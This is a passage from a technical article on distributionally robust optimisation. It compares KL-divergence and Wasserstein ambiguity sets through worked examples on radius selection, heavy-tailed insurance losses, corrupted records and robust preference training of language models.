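$$W_1(Q,P)\ \le\ D\cdot\mathrm{TV}(Q,P)\ \le\ D\,\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}$$

where TV is the total variation distance. To turn P into Q, a plan has to move only a share TV of the mass, and none of it travels farther than D. This gives the first inequality, and the second is Pinsker's inequality. Two distributions with a small KL divergence on a bounded space are therefore also close in Wasserstein distance.

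In the five-number example, D is 9 and a KL radius of 0.1 gives an upper limit of 2.01 on the Wasserstein distance from the data. The KL worst case lies 1.51 from the data. At the subgroup radius of 2.3, the limit exceeds D and is useless, because no two distributions on the space can be farther apart than D.

The Wasserstein distance gives no upper bound on the KL divergence. The KL divergence from the empirical distribution is infinite if any mass moves to a value outside the sample, even when the Wasserstein distance is tiny. Fitting continuous distributions makes the divergence finite, but the same Wasserstein distance can still correspond to very different KL divergences. Shifting a normal distribution by one unit produces a KL divergence of 0.005 if its standard deviation is 10, and 50 if its standard deviation is 0.1.

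A large enough Wasserstein ball can therefore contain a given KL ball, but it may be far too cautious. With the clinic's age groups 40 units apart, the ball needs a radius of 36 to include a population made up entirely of older patients. A ball that large also allows every blood test to be wrong by 36 units.

Rahimian and Mehrotra report a covering rule by Ji and Lejeune that uses a relative of Pinsker's inequality to avoid unknown constants. It applies to data with finitely many possible outcomes:

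$$\varepsilon=\left(D+\tfrac34\right)\left(a+2\sqrt a\right),\qquad a=\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{n}$$

If ten inputs each range from 0 to 1 and the ground cost adds up the changes in all of them, D is 10. At 95 per cent confidence, the rule then gives a radius of 1.21 for 1,000 records. But the rule leaves out the number of possible outcomes, so it is reliable only when there are far more records than outcomes. With a million records spread over a very fine grid, it gives a radius of 0.037, although at least half of the grid lies more than 0.5 from the nearest record.

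### Loss in the target population

A larger ball includes more shifts but makes the model more cautious. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao, Xu and Zhan derive a bound that contains both effects. Let S be the source distribution, which generated the training data, and T the target distribution, on which the model will be used. Let J_S and J_T be the lowest expected losses that any model can reach on each. For a model trained with a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius ε,

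$$\mathbb{E}_T[\ell]-J_T\ \le\ \underbrace{L\inf_{W_1(P,S)\le\varepsilon}W_1(T,P)}_{\text{shift outside the ball}}\;+\;\underbrace{\Lambda(\varepsilon)}_{\text{penalty for robustness}}\;+\;(J_S-J_T)\;+\;\text{sampling error}$$

L is the steepest slope that any model's loss can have. The penalty Λ(ε) is the worst-case loss over the ball minus the expected loss under S, both computed for the model that is best under S. When the data are bounded, the sampling error is of order 1/√n rather than n^(−1/d).

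The term for the shift outside the ball falls as ε grows, and it reaches zero once the ball contains T. Any further increase in ε can only raise the penalty. For ERM, the penalty is zero and the first term is L times the full distance from S to T.

The bound explains the trade-off, but it doesn't prove that robust training beats ERM. Suppose ε equals the distance from S to T. By the definition of the penalty, the best model under S has excess target loss of at most Λ(ε) + J_S − J_T. ERM approaches this model as the sample grows, so with enough data ERM has essentially the same guarantee.

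In the paper's worked example, the ball gives no gain over ERM. The learner chooses θ between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − θz|, and z is always 1 in the source. ERM chooses θ = 1, and so does the robust learner at any radius below 1. Robust satisficing, which accepts a set loss on the source in exchange for less sensitivity to shifts, chooses θ = 0.4 if it tolerates a loss of 0.6. If z becomes 2, the loss is 1 for ERM and the robust learner, and 0.2 for robust satisficing. If z stays at 1, the loss is 0 for ERM and the robust learner, and 0.6 for robust satisficing.

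Li and colleagues argue that training data alone offer no principled way to set the radius, so they ask what each method can do with partial information about the shift. If the learner knows the shift's magnitude, setting ε to that value brings the first term to zero. They tested this on a vendor who stocks two products, each with a mean demand of 50. A missed sale costs 3 for one product and 5 for the other, and an unsold unit costs 1. An unrestricted 1-Wasserstein ball would return the ERM order in this problem, so they used a ball containing only normal distributions with shifted means.

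Across 500 random directions of shift, DRO generally had a lower loss than robust satisficing, which did worse than ERM overall. DRO stocked more of the product whose shortages were expensive. This helped a lot when demand for that product rose and hurt less when demand shifted another way. DRO's advantage over ERM therefore depended on the vendor's costs as well as the radius.

The results changed when the learner knew the direction of the shift but had to guess its size. The true shift was 16 units, and the guesses ranged from a third of that to four times that. When demand rose mainly for the product with expensive shortages and the guess was far too low, both methods could beat ERM, and robust satisficing could beat DRO. When demand rose mainly for the other product, large overestimates made both methods worse than ERM.

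A simulation of ten stores showed a similar risk. The stores could order stock in advance, move it between them, or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. When advance orders cost 5 per unit and the learner overestimated the shift, DRO bought so much stock that it cost substantially more than ERM. At an advance price of 20, DRO ordered less aggressively and could beat robust satisficing. The same error in the radius can therefore raise costs by a little or a lot, depending on the advance price.

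### Cross-validation

In practice, most learners tune the radius by cross-validation. In the version Rahimian and Mehrotra describe, the learner finds the radius that does best on each held-out fold, averages these radii, and then retrains on all the data.

Averaging the radii selected on each fold can mislead, because candidate radii usually span several orders of magnitude. If the selected radii on five folds are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, their average is 0.23, although 0.01 was selected on three of the five. The geometric mean is 0.04. Choosing the candidate with the lowest total loss over all folds avoids the problem.

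A more serious limitation, as with the combined sets, is that random folds all come from the old population, so the test can't measure a future shift and may even select a radius of zero.

Holding out whole hospitals or years makes the test more relevant because each fold then contains a shift that really happened. The selected radius is the one that performed best under those shifts. This method assumes that future shifts will resemble past ones. It also needs records from several places or periods, which many training sets lack.

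Rahimian and Mehrotra also describe a rule for cases where the future may not resemble the data. It balances the harm from two mistakes, assuming that the ball describes the uncertainty correctly. One mistake is to ignore the uncertainty and trust the nominal distribution, and the other is to prepare for the worst possible outcome. The rule chooses the smallest radius at which the two mistakes do equal harm. It needs no data from the target, but the radius depends on the losses and on how bad the worst outcome could be. The rule therefore gives a planner a consistent way to decide how cautious to be, but it doesn't estimate the size of any real shift.

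### Small samples from the target

A few records from the target population can help in choosing a radius, but only coarsely. Choosing between two radii means choosing between the models they produce. In the retirement town, the expected losses of Models A and B are 0.25 and 0.20. If losses are constant within each age group, the clinic needs about 84 patients with known outcomes before the expected difference reaches two standard errors. Choosing among ten radii whose models differ less would require many more patients.

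Ages are easier to collect than outcomes, since the clinic doesn't have to wait for complications. Suppose it records the ages of 50 patients in the town and finds that 30 per cent are over 65. The 95 per cent interval for the true share runs from about 17 to 43 per cent, which corresponds to KL radii from 0.02 to 0.37. With 500 patients, the range of radii narrows to between 0.10 and 0.21.

These records also show the direction of the shift, which a ball around the old data would not use. The clinic can instead centre the ball on reweighted records, much as in the method of Sutter, Krause and Kuhn. With 50 ages, a radius of about 0.045 then covers the whole interval from 17 to 43 per cent, whereas a ball around the original records would need a radius of 0.37. This still assumes that only the age mix has changed.

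### Data that would settle a radius

If the clinic knows nothing about the new population, the best evidence about the size of a shift comes from earlier shifts. Suppose it measures how far the data from each of 19 other sites lie from its own. If the next site comes from the same process as those 19, the probability that it lies farther away than all of them is at most 1 in 20. A radius equal to the largest of the 19 distances therefore covers the next site with 95 per cent confidence. Extra patients at each site make the distances more accurate but can't replace extra sites.

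To set a KL radius, the clinic has to compare the shares of groups, such as age bands, because the divergence between two samples of continuous data is generally infinite. With ten groups and 200 patients per site, sampling error alone produces a divergence of roughly 0.02, which is small compared with the 0.15 for the move to the retirement town. The resulting radius covers changes in group shares but not changes within groups.

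Wasserstein distances can be computed from the raw records, but sampling error again inflates them in high dimensions. Two samples of 1,000 records from the same uniform distribution on the ten-dimensional cube typically lie at least 0.3 apart in 2-Wasserstein distance. The clinic could mistake this gap for a shift and choose a radius that is much too large. It can reduce the error by comparing only the few variables it expects to change, such as the blood tests affected by a new laboratory. If both laboratories can measure the same blood samples, the differences between paired readings directly give an upper bound on the distance.

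## How each ball treats rare outcomes and ordinary ones

The radius limits how much the adversary can change the data in total, and the choice of distance determines how much of that change can go into rare outcomes such as floods or very large insurance claims. The centre of the ball matters just as much, because a KL ball around raw data gives no probability to anything beyond the largest observation, but one of the same radius around a fitted model can make an extreme outcome hundreds of times more likely.

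### Beyond the largest observation

Suppose an insurer's losses, in millions, satisfy P(X > x) = x⁻² for all x ≥ 1. This is a Pareto distribution with tail index β = 2, so doubling the threshold divides the probability of exceeding it by four. The mean loss is 2 million, and the chance of a loss above 100 million is 0.01 per cent.

In about 90 per cent of samples of 1,000 losses, no loss exceeds 100. The worst-case chance of exceeding 100 over a KL ball around such a sample is zero, whatever the radius. A 1-Wasserstein ball with ε = 0.1 lets the adversary move the 1,000 records by 100 units in total. If the two largest losses are 38 and 24, which is typical, moving the first to 100 takes 62 units, and the remaining 38 can move half of the second record's mass there. The worst-case chance is then 1.5 records in 1,000, or 0.15 per cent. That is 15 times the true chance, but it gives the insurer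 a reason to prepare for such losses.

A heavy tail also makes it harder for a Wasserstein ball to cover the true distribution. The sample has no mass beyond its largest record, so any transport plan must move some mass into the missing tail. With a tail index of 1.1, the 1-Wasserstein distance due to this missing tail shrinks only like n^(−1/11) in the sample size n, so halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) cites Pflug and Wozabal (2007) for the general point that the radius needed to cover the true distribution may shrink arbitrarily slowly if the tail is heavy enough.

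### A heavy-tailed model at the centre

Insurers and engineers often fit a distribution to their data to estimate the chance of events larger than any on record. In *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021) derive the worst-case chance of exceeding a high threshold over all distributions in balls around such a model.

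Let p be the model's chance of exceeding x, and q the worst-case chance over a KL ball. The earlier formula for worst-case error rates applies to any event, and for KL it becomes

$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}=\rho$$

For a very high threshold, p and q are both small and the first term dominates. The logarithm of q/p is then close to log(1/p), which is about β log x for a tail that falls like x^(−β). This gives

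$$q\approx\frac{\rho}{\beta\log x}$$

Squaring the threshold only halves this probability.

For the Wasserstein set, Birghila and colleagues use the ground cost |yˢ − zˢ|, where s is at least 1 and smaller than β. Setting s = 1 gives the ordinary 1-Wasserstein ball. Moving a share q of the mass from ordinary outcomes to a distant x costs about q xˢ, so

$$q\approx\varepsilon\,x^{-s}$$

Because nearly all the mass comes from far below x, the designer's choice of s determines the tail index of the worst case, and the tail index of the fitted model doesn't affect it.

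Both formulas are limits for large x, and at x = 100 they are still too low. For the insurer's model with both radii at 0.1, they give 1.09 per cent for KL and 0.10 per cent for 1-Wasserstein. Solving the KL equation exactly gives 2.26 per cent. In the Wasserstein case, the adversary moves all the mass between some level u and 100 up to the threshold, and u must satisfy

$$\int_u^{100}(100-y)\,\frac{2}{y^3}\,dy=0.1$$

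The solution is u ≈ 24.0. Under the model, the probability of exceeding this level is 0.17 per cent. The next table repeats the exact calculation for other thresholds.

| Threshold | Fitted model | 1-Wasserstein ball, ε = 0.1 | KL ball, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.17% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.012% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.000001% | 0.0011% | 0.79% |

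The Wasserstein radius is in millions, like the losses, while the KL radius has no unit, so their equality means little by itself. In this example, however, the balls are similar in size in that each is just large enough to include an ordinary change, a 5 per cent rise in every loss. This change gives a KL divergence of 2 log 1.05, or 0.098, and a 1-Wasserstein distance of 0.1. The balls' worst-case chances of a loss above 100 still differ by a factor of 13.

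A larger Wasserstein radius can match the KL worst case at one threshold, but the KL worst case is still higher further out. With ε = 1.96, the Wasserstein ball's worst-case chance of exceeding 100 is 2.3 per cent, the same as the KL ball's. The chance of exceeding 1,000 is 0.21 per cent for the same Wasserstein ball and 1.2 per cent for the KL ball.

Which ball gives a rare outcome the higher worst-case probability depends on how heavy the tail of the reference distribution is. If that distribution is normal and p is the probability of exceeding x standard deviations, log(1/p) grows like x²/2. The KL worst case then falls like 2ρ/x², faster than the ε/x of the 1-Wasserstein ball. At five standard deviations, with both radii at 0.1, the worst-case probabilities are 1.1 per cent for KL and 3.6 per cent for 1-Wasserstein. With an exponential tail, both fall like 1/x.

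For rare outcomes, some divergences give a smaller worst-case chance than KL, and others give a larger one. According to Birghila and colleagues, a chi-square ball halves the tail index, so the insurer's worst-case chance of a loss above x falls like 1/x, the same rate as for the 1-Wasserstein ball. With a threshold of 100 and a radius of 0.1, the chi-square ball's worst-case chance is 0.33 per cent. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose φ grows only linearly, the worst-case chance levels off above zero as the threshold rises.

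### An infinite worst-case mean

The KL ball around the insurer's model also contains distributions with an infinite mean. A second Pareto distribution, with tail index 1 and therefore P(X > x) = 1/x, has an infinite mean, but its KL divergence from the model is only 1 − log 2, or about 0.31. The divergence is small because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, which has a finite average even though the losses do not.

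A mixture that draws the loss from the second distribution with probability m, and from the model otherwise, has a KL divergence of at most 0.31m from the model, because KL divergence is convex. Every KL ball of positive radius therefore contains such a mixture for some positive m. The mixture's mean is infinite however small m is, so the worst-case mean over the ball is infinite too. Hu and Hong's dual formula gives the same answer, since the average of exp(X/λ) is infinite for every λ.

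In the 1-Wasserstein ball, raising the mean by one unit uses one unit of the radius, so the worst-case mean is 2 + ε, or 2.1 at ε = 0.1. This advantage depends on the loss, since the 1-Wasserstein worst case is infinite for squared error.

If an insurer's policies have an upper limit, the worst-case mean over a KL ball is finite, but it depends strongly on that limit. A chi-square ball gives a finite worst-case mean if the model's variance is finite, which for a Pareto tail requires β above 2.

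### The cost of high reliability

A planner who must keep the chance of a shortage below some level α solves the same problem in reverse, by finding the capacity at which the worst-case chance that demand exceeds it equals α. If demand follows the insurer's Pareto model and both radii are 0.1, the required capacities are as follows.

| Permitted chance of a shortage | Fitted model alone | 1-Wasserstein ball | KL ball |
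|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 8.6 | 19 |
| 1% | 10 | 26 | 2,440 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 157 | 2.7 × 10²³ |

In the earlier hospital example, the permitted chance was 5 per cent, and the KL ball tightens this modestly, to 0.27 per cent under the model. Lowering the permitted chance to 0.1 per cent makes the required capacity unreasonably large.

In *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, Deo and Murthy (2025) prove that this pattern holds for a broad class of planning problems. With heavy tails and a fixed KL radius, the cost grows exponentially in 1/α. They also object to Wasserstein balls, because these make the required capacity in problems like this one grow at least roughly like α^(−1/p), whatever the model's tail. Under a light-tailed model, the capacity needed without robustness grows only like a power of log(1/α), so the Wasserstein ball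 eventually makes the cost many times larger.

Deo and Murthy illustrated the KL result with a simulated network of five factories and 50 distribution centres. The table shows how much more the KL plan with a radius of 0.1 costs than the plan for the fitted model.

| Demand | Reliability of 95% | Reliability of 99.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed (gamma) | 33% | 120% |
| Heavy-tailed | 235% | 9,067% |

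The rows differ in their targets as well as their tails. The light-tailed plan had to meet demand at all 50 centres at once with the stated probability, while the heavy-tailed plan had a separate target for each centre. But the jump from 235 to 9,067 per cent occurs within one row, so it doesn't depend on this difference. The experiment did not include a Wasserstein plan.

Deo and Murthy recommend two alternatives. One is a divergence whose φ grows exponentially, such as φ(t) = (t − 1)²eᵗ, which heavily penalises multiplying a small probability many times. In their simulations, costs under this divergence stayed within the same order of magnitude as those under the fitted model. The other alternative fixes the distribution of demand at each centre and leaves only the dependence between centres uncertain. This raises the cost by at most a constant factor, however strict the target, but it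 gives no protection if the individual distributions are wrong.

A planner could also keep the KL ball and reduce its radius along with α. If ρ equals α, the Pareto planner needs about 2.7 times the capacity implied by the model alone at any strict target, for example 86 instead of 32 at 0.1 per cent. But a ball with ρ = 0.001 lets a group's share rise only from 10 to about 11.4 per cent. The planner would therefore need one radius for shortages and a much larger one for changes in the mix of customers.

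### Danish fire claims

Birghila and colleagues applied their results to 2,167 Danish fire-insurance claims from 1980 to 1990, each above one million kroner. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the top 5 per cent, those above 9.97 million kroner, and estimated a tail index of 2.03. A distribution with this index has a finite mean and a barely finite variance.

The two sets compared were a Wasserstein set with s = 1.5 and a ball based on a Hellinger-type divergence, a φ-divergence whose φ grows like a power of the probability ratio. KL was not included. The Wasserstein radius was 3.2, the distance between the fitted model and the data. The other radius was 0.01, the estimated Hellinger-type divergence between them.

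Over the range that Birghila and colleagues plotted, the Wasserstein worst case had the heavier tail. Both worst cases lay only slightly outside the 95 per cent confidence limits of the fitted model, and they conclude that the model fits these claims well. But the radii measure the gap between the model and the data used to fit it, so the result gives little reassurance that the model would still fit if future claims changed.

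The ranking also reverses for large enough claims. The formula for the Hellinger-type ball gives a worst-case tail index of about 1.32, compared with 1.5 for the Wasserstein set. By these formulas, the Hellinger-type ball gives the higher worst-case probability only for claims above a billion kroner, so the reversal has little practical importance here.

A KL ball could have allowed a much higher probability for rare events than the Hellinger-type ball in the Danish comparison. If an event has a 0.01 per cent chance under the model, the Hellinger-type ball allows that chance to rise to about 0.06 per cent, while a KL ball with ρ = 0.01 would allow about 0.38 per cent. The comparison therefore can't support a general claim that Wasserstein sets are more cautious about extremes than divergence balls.

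Birghila and colleagues could use the confidence interval for the tail index to choose the order of the Hellinger-type divergence, but they had no similar rule for choosing s. They report that the bounds changed little with s and that an accurate radius mattered more.

### Small shifts and changed shares

Most changes in a population affect ordinary outcomes. A new laboratory may read every blood test two units high, or a new branch may have more older patients. The next table compares how balls around raw data treat such changes and a single gross error. It assumes the two age groups lie 40 units apart in the ground cost and are otherwise alike.

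| Change from the old data | KL divergence | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading rises by 2 units, to values not in the data | Infinite | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Older patients rise from 10 to 30% | 0.15 | 8 | 17.9 | 40 |
| Older patients rise from 1 to 2% | 0.004 | 0.4 | 4 | 40 |
| One reading in 1,000 rises by 1,000 units | Infinite | 1 | 31.6 | 1,000 |

If every point moves by the same small amount h, the Wasserstein distance is at most h for every order p. If a share m of the mass has to cross a gap of size D between two groups, the distance is D m^(1/p). A change in shares therefore requires a larger radius when the groups are farther apart, and the gap matters more as p rises. With p = ∞, the ball needs a radius of at least 40 to allow any change in the age mix.

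Raising the order p of a Wasserstein ball helps a learner avoid implausible extremes but gives up some protection against subgroup shift. Under the worst-case distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls roughly like x^(−p), so a higher p gives a lighter tail. With a higher p, gross errors in a few records also use up more of the ball's radius, but so do changes in group shares, so a ball of the same radius covers smaller changes in those shares.

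KL balls do not distinguish between rare groups and rare disasters. At ρ = 0.1, the probability of any event that makes up 1 per cent of the data can rise to 8.1 per cent, whether the event is a small group of patients or a catastrophic flood. In a Wasserstein ball, the increase depends on how far the event lies from ordinary outcomes, but it can still be large. In the power-grid example of Shen and colleagues, a Wasserstein ball raised the probability of an extreme outcome from 1 per cent to 8.5 per cent.

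Fitting a model also changes how a KL ball treats ordinary outcomes. A small KL ball around a normal distribution fitted to the blood tests can contain the new laboratory's readings, while no KL ball around the raw data does. This protection depends on how well the normality assumption holds.

### Corrupted records

Data-entry errors and wrong labels can produce rare outcomes that a learner should ignore. Suppose 99 of 100 records have a loss of 1 and the last has a loss of 50 because someone mistyped a value. The average loss is 1.49, and the bad record accounts for a third of it. In a KL ball with ρ = 0.1, the adversary raises the bad record's weight to 8.1 per cent. The worst-case loss is 4.9, and four-fifths of it comes from that record.

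*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gave early evidence of the damage. Zhai and colleagues trained neural networks on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, using ERM, CVaR and a chi-square ball. Both robust methods were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 hardest of the 5,049 training records, in five rounds, the robust methods became accurate and stable. The removed records may have included unusual but genuine cases, so this test alone does not show that errors caused the trouble. More convincingly, when they flipped 20 per cent of the labels in the cleaned data, ERM became only slightly worse, while both robust methods became much worse.

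Their remedy, also called DORO, discards the small share of records with the highest losses in each training batch and applies the robust objective to the rest. The table shows accuracy in the worst group, in per cent.

| Dataset and task | ERM | CVaR | CVaR, trimmed | Chi-square | Chi-square, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, reoffending | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA, blond hair in photographs | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
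| CivilComments, toxic comments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

Trimming raised worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, although the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap in three of them. Zhai and colleagues also used group labels to choose the final models, and those labels are unavailable when the groups are hidden. They did not test KL, but it should be at least as vulnerable to outliers, because a KL ball large enough to protect a group of a given size lets a single record take more weight than CVaR or chi-square does.

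Choosing how much to trim is difficult because, as Hashimoto and colleagues warned, outliers can resemble a minority. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8 per cent of the data, so trimming 1 per cent could discard the entire group if the model does badly on it. In one series of CelebA tests, worst-group accuracy peaked when Zhai and colleagues trimmed 0.5 per cent and fell when they trimmed much more. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) nevertheless uses the same kind of filter with a smoother robust method, which also tends to give outliers too much weight.

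For convex losses on unrestricted data, the 1-Wasserstein ball adds a penalty that doesn't depend on any record, so an outlier has the same influence on training as it does in ERM. With p = 2, the penalty depends on the loss's slopes at the data points, and under squared error an outlier has the steepest slope. *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) describes a related effect for total variation balls, in which the worst case typically pushes outlying points further out.

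Rare but large errors can greatly increase the Wasserstein distance. If one reading in 1,000 is wrong by 1,000 units, the 2-Wasserstein distance between the corrupted data and the clean data is about 31.6. A ball around the corrupted data needs a radius that large to contain the clean data, and it then also allows every reading to be wrong by 31.6 units. By contrast, even a tiny KL ball contains the 999 good records, because their divergence from the full data is only log(1/0.999), or about 0.001. The worst-case loss over that ball is still an upper limit on the loss over the good records, even when the bad record distorts the model.

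Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, modify the Wasserstein distance to ignore a fixed share η of the mass, chosen to reduce the distance most. On its own, this would let the adversary place a share η of the mass anywhere without increasing the distance. They therefore also require every distribution in the set to have limited spread, such as a bounded covariance. For p = 1 and a loss with bounded slope, the extra loss from corruption is then at most of order √(dη), where d is the number of dimensions. They note that with ordinary Wasserstein training, corruption can make the excess loss arbitrarily large in some simple regression problems.

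Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that a learner should treat errors in the training data separately from later distribution shift, rather than use one set to cover both. They keep an ordinary 1-Wasserstein ball around the clean distribution and estimate the robust objective from corrupted data. During training, their algorithm replaces certain averages of the inputs with estimates that a few extreme records can't distort. The error in the robust objective is of order √η and does not grow with the number of inputs, although the required sample size does. The guarantee covers linear models with convex losses of limited slope, so it does not extend to neural networks.

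KL reweighting can also repair a Wasserstein distance. Jacobs, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport*, study how to fit a simulation model to data, which is a different task from robust training. If they fit the mean of a normal distribution by minimising the 2-Wasserstein distance, and 1 per cent of the data lies 1,000 units away, the estimate moves by 10 units. Moving the bad data further away increases the error without limit. They therefore allow the fit to reweight the data first, at a price:

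$$\inf_{Q}\ \left\{\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+W_2(P_\theta,Q)^2\right\}$$

Here P is the distribution of the data, P_θ is the simulation model, and λ controls how freely the method can reweight the data. Removing the bad 1 per cent adds 0.01 to the KL divergence, while transporting it 1,000 units adds about 10,000 to the squared Wasserstein distance. With λ = 1, the best fit almost entirely ignores the bad data. If λ is too small, the method behaves like the ordinary Wasserstein fit, and if λ is very large, the fitted model may collapse onto a single data point. This reweighting lowers the weight of distant points because it minimises the distance, whereas the adversary in a KL ball raises the weight of points with high losses.

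## Losses of neural networks trained with each ball

The network's worst-case loss over its own ball and its loss on a shifted test set both measure how well robust training has worked. The worst-case loss can be low while the test loss is high, because the real shift may lie outside the ball or the network may have memorised its training examples. With a Wasserstein ball, the worst-case loss is usually an estimate, because nobody can search every possible change to an image or a sentence.

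### Both balls on language models

Xu and colleagues trained language models on preference data with each ball and compared the results. Their starting point is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example has a prompt s, a preferred response a⁺ and a rejected response a⁻. Training compares the probability that the model π gives each response with the probability under a fixed reference model π₀, which is usually the model before this stage of training. The loss is

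$$\ell=\log\left(1+e^{-b\,h}\right),\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(a^{+}|s)}{\pi_0(a^{+}|s)}-\log\frac{\pi(a^{-}|s)}{\pi_0(a^{-}|s)}$$

where b is a constant. At the start h is zero and every example has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, h rises to 1.39. With b = 0.1, the loss then falls to 0.626. This is the logistic loss of a classifier that predicts which response a rater will prefer. If new users prefer the other response to the same prompt, they create a Y|X shift.

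The KL version gives each example a softmax weight proportional to exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the example's loss and τ is the fixed temperature. Each processor holds only a few examples, so Xu and colleagues collect the losses from all processors before computing the weights. At τ = 0.005, a setting they used for the larger models, an example whose loss is 0.01 above another's gets 7.4 times the weight. The KL radius implied by τ is zero at the start, when all losses are equal, and grows as they spread out. The radius is about 2 if the losses in a large batch follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01.

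For the Wasserstein version, Xu and colleagues compute the gradient penalty using the embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. In theory, the penalty should be c times the root-mean-square gradient, but small batches make this estimate noisy. They therefore use c times the mean squared gradient, which they justify as an upper bound. This is an upper bound only if the mean squared gradient is at least 1. If the root-mean-square gradient is 0.1, the penalty they use is a tenth of the theoretical one.

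Squaring the penalty also means that the learner fixes a transport coefficient γ rather than the ball's radius. Moving an example a short distance t raises its loss by about gt, where g is the slope of the loss at that example, and the adversary's objective subtracts γt² for the move. The adversary can gain at most about g²/(4γ), so a penalty of c times the squared gradient corresponds to fixing γ at 1/(4c), just as the KL version fixes a temperature. With c = 0.005, γ is 50 and each example moves by 0.01g. Both radii change during training, and equal values of τ and c don't make the two balls comparable in size.

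### Three tests of preference shift

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small, old language model, and a second network that scored texts for emotions such as fear and anger. The training labels came from a score weighted 10 per cent anger and 90 per cent fear, and the tests gradually raised the share of anger. Ordinary DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the mixture changed. Both robust versions stayed stable across the range and beat DPO when the mixture shifted. The same happened when the two scores were multiplied instead of averaged.

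This shift fits easily in a KL ball because the labels are noisy. The emotion scores lie between 0 and 1, and the labelling model chooses the higher-scoring response with probability 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. This probability is at most 73 per cent. In the most extreme pair, the chance of choosing the more fearful response falls from 69 per cent in training to 27 per cent under anger alone, a KL divergence of about 0.37. If the prompts and responses stay the same, a KL ball of radius 0.4 around the distribution that generated the labels contains the whole shift.

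The second experiment used a LLaMA model with one billion parameters and ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 objectives, such as honesty and coherence. Xu and colleagues trained on the average of two objectives and tested on five, three of which were not used in training. They did this for three pairs of training objectives, and both robust versions beat DPO on all five measures each time. Because the robust versions also beat DPO on the objectives used in training, some of the gain probably came from better training in general and had little to do with the shift.

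For the third experiment, Xu and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt and paired the responses that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest. They then tested the trained models on six public benchmarks. The table gives scores from 0 to 1. Where KL or Wasserstein had two settings, it shows the better one.

| Model and training | Following instructions | Mixed hard tasks | Maths | Graduate science | Multi-step reasoning | Broad knowledge |
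|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, ordinary DPO | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1B, Wasserstein | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1B, KL | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 3B, ordinary DPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B, Wasserstein | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B, KL | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 8B, ordinary DPO | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
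| 8B, KL | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The 3B model scores much higher on instruction following and maths when trained with the KL ball than with the Wasserstein ball. The 1B model does about equally well with either, averaging 0.293 over the six benchmarks with KL and 0.292 with Wasserstein. There is no Wasserstein result for the 8B model, where KL training lowered the multi-step reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36.

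These benchmarks are a poor test of preference shift. A maths problem has the same correct answer whoever asks it, so the scores show which abilities survived preference training. On one set of hard algebra problems, the 8B model scored 0.04 after ordinary DPO and 0.44 after KL training. The table has no scores from before preference training, so it is unclear whether KL training taught the model something or ordinary DPO damaged an ability it already had.

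The experiments are evidence that robust training can improve on ordinary DPO, but much weaker evidence that KL sets work better than Wasserstein sets, because the radii were not matched and the Wasserstein penalty relied on two successive approximations.

### Faster error rates and a regression method

For both balls, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the trained parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. At the slower rate, halving the error would take 16 times as much data instead of four times. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, point out a gap in the proofs, which apply a bound for one fixed model to a model chosen from the same data. Sahu and Wells supply the missing step, then prove the n^(−1/2) rate for both balls with a different training loss.

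That loss comes from an existing method called REBEL, which uses the size of a preference as well as its direction. In each round the current model writes two responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Training then minimises

$$\left(\frac{h'}{\eta}-(r_1-r_2)\right)^2$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, η is a step size, and h′ is the change since the start of the round in the log-probability of the first response minus that of the second. With η = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the target for h′ is 0.8, so the odds of the first response against the second should rise by a factor of about 2.2. DPO would record only that the first response was better.

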